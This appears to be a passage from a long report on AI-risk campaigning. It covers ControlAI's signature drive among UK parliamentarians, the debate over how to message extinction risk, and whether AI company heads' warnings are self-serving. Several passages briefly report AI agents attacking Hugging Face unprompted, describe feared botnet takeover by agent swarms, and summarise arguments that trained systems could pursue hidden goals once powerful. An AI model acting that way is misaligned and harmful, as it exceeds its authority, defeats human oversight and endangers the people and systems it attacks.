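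### How good are 125 signatures?

The fullest assessment of the campaign is an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. They took much of their data from ControlAI and let it comment on a draft. They disclosed all this and concluded that ControlAI's work with lawmakers is among the most cost-effective things a donor worried about superintelligence could fund.

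By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 47 were MPs, or 7 per cent of the House of Commons. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with about three full-time staff, out of 9 to 15 in total, working on British lawmakers.

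About 48.5 per cent of the lawmakers who met ControlAI without already supporting it later signed. The early rate was about one in three, so later briefings must have succeeded more often, unless some of the early group signed afterwards. The 48.5 per cent covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, and they were presumably more interested than the rest. It also leaves out anyone who signed by e-mail or before the meeting began. If all 160 meetings had been first briefings of one lawmaker each, 48.5 per cent would give about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would have come from people who signed without a briefing and may have known much less about what they were signing.

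The assessors compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. Several of the comparisons are weak because Greenpeace's campaign collected pledges from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors, and the anti-poverty charity Results UK counts members of parliamentary groups built up over 40 years. The table uses the assessors' figures for the most comparable campaigns, but counts only MPs.

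| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 47 | 16 months | 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |

On this count, ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The assessment measures from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Starting from September lowers ControlAI's rate to about 28 MPs a year.

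The MP count understates ControlAI's work, because its staff also spent much of their time on peers and the devolved legislatures. The other campaigns also had advantages, since most people in Britain already had a view on climate change or the European Union, and Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch. The Big Ask's 412 MPs signed an early day motion, a formal parliamentary motion that commits its signatories to very little. ControlAI did well for a group with an unfamiliar subject and no allies in Parliament, but the figures don't show that it was exceptionally fast.

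One of the assessors' percentages also looks wrong. They write that ControlAI reached about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, against 6.8 per cent of councillors for the Palestine campaign. If 125 signatories are 8.9 per cent, the total is about 1,400 parliamentarians, which is roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses alone. If the assessors counted only those houses, they should also have excluded the 32 devolved signatories, which would reduce the share to 6.6 per cent.

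The assessors also chose well-known, fairly successful campaigns. This sets a high standard for recruitment, but the comparison can't show how often campaigns collect many signatures and change nothing. Friends of the Earth got its climate law in 2008, but Zero Hour, which has about four times as many supporting MPs as ControlAI, is still campaigning for its bill.

### Meetings with ministers

ControlAI spent most of its effort on backbenchers, while AI companies concentrated on ministers, who control most of the House of Commons' time for legislation. In official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025, the assessors counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the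 industry combined.

As the assessors say, this comparison isn't like for like. ControlAI's 160 meetings were mostly with people whose diaries the government doesn't publish, and they included a briefing for the Prime Minister's office. A company that meets a minister about AI may want to discuss a data centre or a tax rule rather than extinction, and meeting businesses is part of a minister's job. But the gap is so large that, even after generous allowance for these differences, ministers would still hear far more from companies than from ControlAI. A statement signed by 47 MPs puts some pressure on a government, but it doesn't bring ControlAI into the conversations where ministers work out their policy.

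### The argument for saying it plainly

ControlAI's insistence on the word "extinction" reflects a wider argument about honesty. In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, published the essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They accused people working on AI safety of privately wanting to halt the race towards superintelligence while publicly backing milder measures, such as companies' own promises to add safeguards as their systems improved.

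On their account, this silence reinforces itself. Politicians who hear only mild proposals conclude that no serious expert wants a halt. Anyone who then asks for one looks like an extremist, which gives other experts another reason to keep quiet. The cycle ends only when enough people say what they think and everyone can see that others agree. García Martínez calls this building "common knowledge" and says it is the campaign's purpose.

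The word "lying" is unfair to some of the people Leahy and Alfour had in mind. An expert may sincerely prefer safeguards to a halt, or may support a weak law as a first step and say so. But the argument about silence doesn't depend on anyone having lied. If 50 experts want a halt and only two say so, a minister will underestimate support for a halt, whatever reasons the other 48 had for staying silent.

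Nate Soares of MIRI focused more on the speaker's manner in his 2025 post "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger". He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker. Mentioning extinction apologetically teaches them that the idea is embarrassing, and they respond more seriously when the speaker treats it as a sensible worry shared by leading scientists. Soares relied largely on his own conversations and on prominent people's praise for his forthcoming book. The praise is weak evidence, because people who disliked the book would not have agreed to endorse it.

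He and Yudkowsky published the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow an AI system by training it and can't choose exactly which goals it ends up with. A system that behaves well in training may therefore pursue something else once it has more power, much as people who evolved to seek out sugar now drink artificially sweetened soda. A superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would take the resources humans need to live, and humans would have no second chance to correct the mistake. Soares and Yudkowsky want an international treaty to stop anyone from building one.

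Many researchers accept that training is imprecise but don't accept that the result would almost certainly be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares are being candid in their title because they believe it, but the same words would be dishonest from someone who put the risk at 5 per cent, as the median researcher did in the survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite. Campaigners who each say exactly what they think therefore have no common slogan. ControlAI avoided this problem in its statement by reporting what others had said.

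*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a small survey of 89 people who attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about the book at Harvard that March. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

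The event didn't put newcomers off. But the audience had chosen to come, and 93 per cent already thought the risk should be a global priority. The survey had no comparison group and measured opinions only around the event, so the change may have faded. Newcomers had more to learn than experts and were less able to spot a weak argument, and either could explain the difference between the two groups.

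### Starting with jobs and children

Other campaigners think that talk of extinction is a poor way to rouse the public. "From Catastrophic to Concrete", a 2025 paper by Philip Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get people to care about AI risk, argues that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see how a story about superintelligence involves them. When Trippenbach's team tested messages on about a thousand people, those about risks to jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst.

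Seismic has also surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries and found widespread worry about everyday matters such as AI replacing human relationships. Campaigners have since cited Seismic when claiming that public concern about losing control of AI roughly halved in two years, even as warnings of extinction became more common. That comparison is only meaningful if similar groups of people were asked the same question both times. Even then, it wouldn't show that the warnings caused the fall.

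A March 2026 experiment by the Social Change Lab, a British research group, gives more direct support. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and scored how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The scale seems to set the most effective subject at 100, so the scores rank the subjects but don't measure how many people would act.

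These results don't contradict ControlAI's, because the two audiences are different. A member of the public reads a short text and has many other things to do. A lawmaker who has agreed to a briefing listens for 45 minutes, can ask questions, and thinks about national security as part of the job. ControlAI's figures suggest that the audience matters. Its British subscribers sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, which the assessors estimate produced 5 to 10 signatures by themselves, while the briefings produced many times more.

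Leahy and Alfour would presumably object that a campaign about children and chatbots will produce a law limited to those subjects, and that lawmakers may feel tricked if they later learn that the campaigners' real worry was extinction. This is a fair warning to campaigners who hide the larger concern, but it doesn't apply to those who care about both and say so. Supporters of the concrete approach hope that people who get involved over a local or family matter will later support wider controls, though the message tests didn't follow anyone long enough to find out.

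ControlAI has also benefited from political attention to concrete harms. García Martínez writes that sexualised deepfakes, which became a political issue in Britain, led some parliamentarians to question whether existing law was adequate and to look further into AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that a campaign can probably also talk about extinction without making people less worried about immediate harms.

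### Competence and confidence

García Martínez distinguishes being competent from sounding confident. She writes that Parliament is full of people trying to influence lawmakers, so confidence there is "cheap and often suspect". If she were an MP, she would rather work with someone competent than with a good performer.

In her account, competent briefers know their own subject in enough detail that it shows in how they speak. They make clear how certain they are of each claim. When a question falls outside their field, they say so and tell the lawmaker to take their answer "with a pinch of salt". Suppose an MP asks whether American controls on chip exports are working. A briefer with only a general knowledge of the controls can give an impression, but should label it as one so that the MP doesn't repeat it in a debate as an expert's finding.

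Admitting ignorance makes sense for a group that may need to see the same lawmaker again. It gives an MP a reason to trust the briefer on other points, whereas a bluff later exposed by the MP's adviser would cast doubt on everything else the briefer had said. She also tells campaigners to keep the same message for every party, since lawmakers compare notes. Like Salamon's advice about reputation, hers is based on experience rather than measurement.

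ControlAI's public claims are less careful. García Martínez herself writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably", as if this were established. Nobody has shown how to do it, but that doesn't prove it's impossible. Miotti, the group's founder, goes further in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an opinion article for the radio station LBC. He writes that slowing down the path to superintelligence "would do nothing" to reduce the threat. But extra years might well give researchers time to make such systems safer, and he could have argued instead that this would not be enough. An MP who has heard a careful briefing and then reads the article has reason to wonder how certain the group really is.

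### From signatures to legislation

On 18 March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, known as NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, had drafted it with the organisation's help, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. It would also require a report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

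The government has since rejected a "kill switch" for AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. When the government described the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 30 November, it mentioned tougher rules for data centres and essential services but no power to shut down an AI system.

Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence altogether. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI wrote the bill. It would create criminal offences, restrict work that could lead to superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. It defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security by overriding or evading the people in charge. This definition avoids an argument about how to measure intelligence, but a developer might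 not know that a system was illegal until it had built it. The restrictions on earlier work are meant to prevent that, so the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on how ministers drew them.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. These signatures are stronger evidence of support than the earlier 125, because the lawmakers were asking for a specific law that the government opposed. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but backbench bills rarely become law without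 the government's help.

The campaign has also been accused of having a vested interest. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a partisan article attacking a similar bill in the US Senate, alleged that ControlAI's funder Jaan Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic. Even if he was, protecting that investment would be a strange motive for this campaign, because a ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic along with everyone else. An investor who wanted to protect the company would do better to support rules that it could meet and its rivals couldn't.

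Ministers' language changed that autumn. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at Imperial College London that the government took the warnings from companies and their employees extremely seriously. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", without saying what that would involve. A few days earlier, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) had described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

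On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his response. He would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" under which humans always keep control of AI systems, developers report dangers and independent experts check their work. The Budget had also provided another £500 million for purposes including testing advanced AI and defending against cyber attacks.

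This is a real change in priority. It fits the argument in *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, that governments become more willing to impose restrictions that cost money once they treat AI as a security matter. ControlAI had described superintelligence as a security threat since its first statement, and its supporters had asked Burnham to use the G20.

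But Burnham gave other reasons for acting. He cited the government's AI Security Institute (founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute) and his conversations with the heads of AI laboratories. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a cyber attack that Burnham said had used AI tools had just disrupted Britain's welfare department. ControlAI's briefings may have made MPs readier to accept what he told them, but the public record doesn't show that they changed his mind.

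He had not adopted the group's policy either. The November announcement contained no ban on superintelligence, and it did not include the 125 lawmakers' original request, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

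## AI companies: warnings from firms that stand to profit

When Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point, he cited his conversations with the heads of AI laboratories. These executives see systems that outsiders can't, so their warnings deserve attention, but they also sell those systems and have a vested interest in what governments do next.

Critics make three accusations that are easily confused: that talk of danger advertises the companies' products, that rules against the danger would keep out competitors, and that a slowdown would ease the companies' finances. An executive could be guilty of one but not the others.

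### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

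Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei took the word "pacing" from the employees' July letter and said it did not mean halting the training of new models.

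Other company heads responded quickly. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

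The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Six days later, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that recommended steps similar to Amodei's evaluators. But the company heads did not get a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

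These executives could meet national leaders without warning of existential risk. Sunak had met three of them in May 2023, and British ministers had met the industry and its allies hundreds of times. The warnings probably did more to change what the meetings were about than to secure them. The Security Council would have had little reason to invite two chief executives only to describe their products.

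### Danger as an advertisement

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) summarizes the charge that these warnings are advertising before rejecting it: an AI that could wipe out humanity "must be smart enough for your business workflow". The charge has some precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. Newspapers around the world covered it as too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

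Investors are a more plausible audience than customers for warnings that serve as advertising. A business that wants help with its accounts has no use for software that might break into another company's computers. Investors, though, want to know how much of the economy AI could take over, and a warning about superintelligence assumes, as the sales pitch does, that AI will become very capable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

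Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, and that the price then rose to $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. The warnings evidently did not deter investors. They may not have attracted them either, since Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was roughly 13 times what it had been a year earlier, and that growth alone would draw investors.

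Amodei's essay also included bad publicity for Anthropic, because he wrote that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, had happened there. An advertiser trying to make a product sound powerful could have cited its scientific results instead.

### Baptists, bootleggers and start-ups

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the competition charge in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

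Andreessen (2023) based his central analogy on Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed drink was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban shut down their legal competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle had used the pair in 1983 to explain why some regulations attract odd allies. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and free, open models. He thought the bootleggers usually win, citing American banking reform after 2008, which left the biggest banks bigger.

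This argument is stronger than a simple accusation of lying because it works even if most of those giving warnings are sincere. Andreessen could also point to Altman, who had told a Senate committee three weeks earlier that a new agency should license the most capable AI models, although he also said that the rules shouldn't burden small start-ups.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had written that he was "deeply afraid"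 of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Amodei rejected the accusation and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic. Amodei said that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, put its main duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

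The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush small start-ups with paperwork, though Lawfare, a website on law and security, notes that start-ups dispute how much such exemptions spare them. It's a weaker answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden medium-sized rivals. If, for example, compliance cost every large developer $20 million a year, a company that had just reached $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4 per cent of it on compliance. Anthropic, which took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, would spend roughly 0.03 per cent of a year's revenue at that quarterly rate.

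The companies' own lobbying doesn't fit the charge well either. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and submit to outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though they should have welcomed it if strict rules protect large companies. Anthropic asked for a weaker version, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Andreessen's firm, which invests in AI start-ups, also opposed the bill, so his side has a vested interest too.

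### Would a slowdown pay?

Three days after Amodei's essay, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that money might be the real reason he wrote it. Their article in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending so fast that a slowdown could suit them. It described the companies' plans to coordinate as "cartelization" and noted that Altman, citing safety, had just put off selling shares in OpenAI.

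A joint slowdown could raise profits. Suppose two companies each spend $50 billion a year on better models, and each ends up with half the market. If both cut their spending to $25 billion, each would keep its half and save $25 billion a year. Neither could safely do this alone, because the other would take its customers. Competition law normally forbids such agreements because they let companies profit by competing less, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics could cite that phrase as evidence of self-interest, but any rule that all competitors obey, including a good one, would preserve commercial advantage in the same way.

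Anthropic published its accounts when it sold shares, so outsiders can now check part of the argument. It lost $104 billion in nine months, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of financing agreements as the company became more valuable. The remaining loss was about $9.7 billion, on revenue of $33.2 billion. Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895 billion on computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. The share sale raised about $79.4 billion for the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That would cover the computing payments due in the first year.

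The remaining $825 billion or so gives Anthropic a reason to keep growing, because slowing down wouldn't cancel its data centre contracts and it needs better products to pay for them. A slowdown could still save money on computing that Anthropic hasn't yet ordered. The accounts therefore weaken the claim that the company urgently needed relief, but they don't rule out that it would benefit from a slowdown over several years.

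Investors didn't seem to mind a slowdown. When Amodei announced further measures to slow down on 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That would fit with investors thinking a less intense race would help the leader. But share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic's had fallen below $83 only the week before.

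Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he still asked why the company winning the AI race should help decide how fast everyone may develop AI. His objection doesn't depend on the company's accounts.

### Alexander's reply

On 15 October 2026 Alexander replied to all these theories, calling them "clearly false" and giving three reasons. He has taken a side in this debate as a co-writer of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI might destroy humanity.

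Alexander's first reason is that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He points out that in 2023 Hinton left Google and Bengio turned to campaigning. He also cites people who left AI companies, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried, but Alexander remarks that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company.

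Alexander's broadest evidence is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. In a 2023 survey by the same group, the share who gave at least 10 per cent ranged from 38 to 51 per cent depending on the wording of the question. The newer figure is in line with those results, but its being just over half isn't very significant, since the wording can affect the share that much.

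The researchers answered in December 2024, 21 months before Amodei's essay, so they were not reacting to his campaign or to the Hugging Face attack. That makes their answers better evidence of whether the fear existed independently, but the researchers gave no opinion on slowing down in 2026. Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher now. The overall totals show that a great many people with no shares in Anthropic take the danger seriously, but separate results for academics and company employees would be needed to show that academics are "just as concerned".

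His second reason is that the company heads gave these warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a long strategy discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety as their number grew. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. In February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

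This evidence is hard to dismiss, because Amodei could not have invented a fear in 2013 to raise the share price of a company he started in 2021. If a speaker would have given the same warning with nothing to sell, listeners should treat it more like the neutral expert's warning than the profiteer's in the hypothetical example at the start.

Amodei's proposed remedy has changed more than his fear. He wrote in September that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Anthropic was also far behind OpenAI in 2023, and by 2026 it was ahead. His technical reason may well be the true one, but his record of sincere worry can't show whether Anthropic's commercial position also influenced his timing, and he might not know himself.

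Alexander's third reason is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events in Washington give this some support. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Neither was clearly a punishment for its warnings, but if the company was trying to frighten officials into protecting it, it had little success. Members of Congress had also used the industry's warnings to justify proposing a ban on superintelligence, which the companies hope to build. Still, companies do sometimes adopt foolish strategies, so this is the weakest of the three reasons.

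Together, the three reasons make it very unlikely that company heads made up the danger, but the particular rules a company supports may still benefit that company.

### The leaked bill

The day after Alexander's post, Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes its terms. The government could block an AI model only if officials foresaw an imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a cyber attack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order, and no other agency could stop a model on its own. The law would also override some state rules on disclosure, audits and incident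 reporting.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from two members of the House, and that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. This criticism is more pointed because Washington had just forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June, and under the draft the government would have had to persuade a judge first. A company might reasonably want a court to review such an order, but Anthropic was also telling the public that disaster could be months away.

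Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, was less critical. He called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A spokesperson for Anthropic said the draft would let the government block or deter dangerous uses of the most powerful models. The draft would also have required testing, independent evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The draft contradicts that position only if the federal law it proposed was not strong, as critics argued.

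The leak prompted a different accusation of regulatory capture. Andreessen and Sacks had accused companies of wanting heavy rules that only they could afford. Hashim complained that the rules in Anthropic's draft were too light and could head off stricter ones. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework on which Anthropic based the draft would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. Most start-ups would be exempt. Either strategy would count as capture, but evidence that the bill is weak doesn't support Sacks's theory and, if anything, counts against it.

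On 30 November, Amodei (2026) took a tougher position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a wider power to control the pace of progress. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training or internal use of a model as well as its release. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. States could pass stricter laws.

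Amodei also announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day waiting period for self-improvement. He described these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The delay is a sacrifice if a rival uses the time to catch up, but Anthropic keeps selling its existing models meanwhile, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it is giving up. Asking for a legally required wait of 60 days while voluntarily adopting one of 14 isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a company that waits alone can lose customers to one that doesn't.

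The evaluators had started work by then. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomed them but judged that the laboratories were withholding some of the access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He agreed with Amodei that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Bullock praising Amodei's essay but saying that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He wrote that the company had supported only one federal bill, which did none of the sensible things in the essay. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws. To let the company prove him wrong, he proposed that somebody write the bill Amodei described and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. This is a better test than further argument about Amodei's motives,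 because it asks the company to do something it would avoid if its critics were right.

Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, worried instead that companies could carry on as before "with a stamp of approval", because regulators don't know how to tell whether a future model is dangerous. That could happen even if Amodei was sincere and got every rule he asked for.

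### Advocates paid by donors

Andreessen's charge extended beyond chief executives. He wrote that people who receive a salary or grants to encourage panic about AI are probably bootleggers too, even if they look like Baptists. A campaigner who owns no shares can still gain a job, a larger organisation or influence with a senator.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing Congress's attention away from present harms to speculative disasters, and steering it towards licences that would favour the leading companies.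 Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied pushing an agenda. They said Horizon made its own decisions and the fellows worked for the offices that hosted them. Outside groups have paid for scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, because Congress employs few of its own. In December 2023, Politico reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were helping pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific society. A senator who refused all such help would probably have to rely more on lobbyists.

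The denial answers the suggestion that donors gave the fellows orders, but donors can have influence without giving any. A programme may attract applicants who share its donor's worries, and an office with one AI specialist will hear a lot about whatever that specialist considers important. Knowing who paid can't show whether this happened. That would require comparing the applicants with those Horizon chose, and the work of offices that had a fellow with that of similar offices that didn't. Fellows also have a much weaker financial motive than a chief executive, since they gain nothing when Anthropic's shares rise.

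### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

The easiest remedy is for speakers to disclose their interests so that listeners can allow for them, but this works less well than it sounds. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. A minister who knows that Amodei owns shares in Anthropic still has to guess how much to discount his warnings.

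Recusal means staying out of decisions in which one has an interest. A congressional fellow whose funder has invested in an AI company could avoid working on licences for AI companies, although an AI fellow who avoided everything that might affect the funder would have little left to do. The head of an AI company could stay out of drafting the law but would still have to give evidence, because nobody else knows as much about the company's systems.

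People who warn about AI can remove a financial conflict of interest by divesting. In July 2024 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, announced that he would give up his shares in Gray Swan, a start-up he had co-founded that tests the safety of AI systems. The center's campaigning arm was a sponsor of SB 1047, and critics said that a law requiring audits would bring Gray Swan customers. Hendrycks said he was divesting to send a clear signal, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

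Hendrycks gave up his shares only after critics had complained, and nobody knows what shares in such a young company would have been worth. Still, divesting addressed the specific accusation, since he would no longer profit if the law created work for auditors. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Divesting could not have addressed that objection, which was to the bill rather than to Hendrycks.

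Company heads would find his example hard to follow. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, which reduces what they personally gain from a high share price, but they would still run a company whose influence grows with its sales. A government can instead get information from people who don't depend on the company. Anthropic's October draft would have let AI companies pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the findings, but an evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have had a reason to be lenient.

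## Jacob Coxon's resignation: a warning from someone who gave up money

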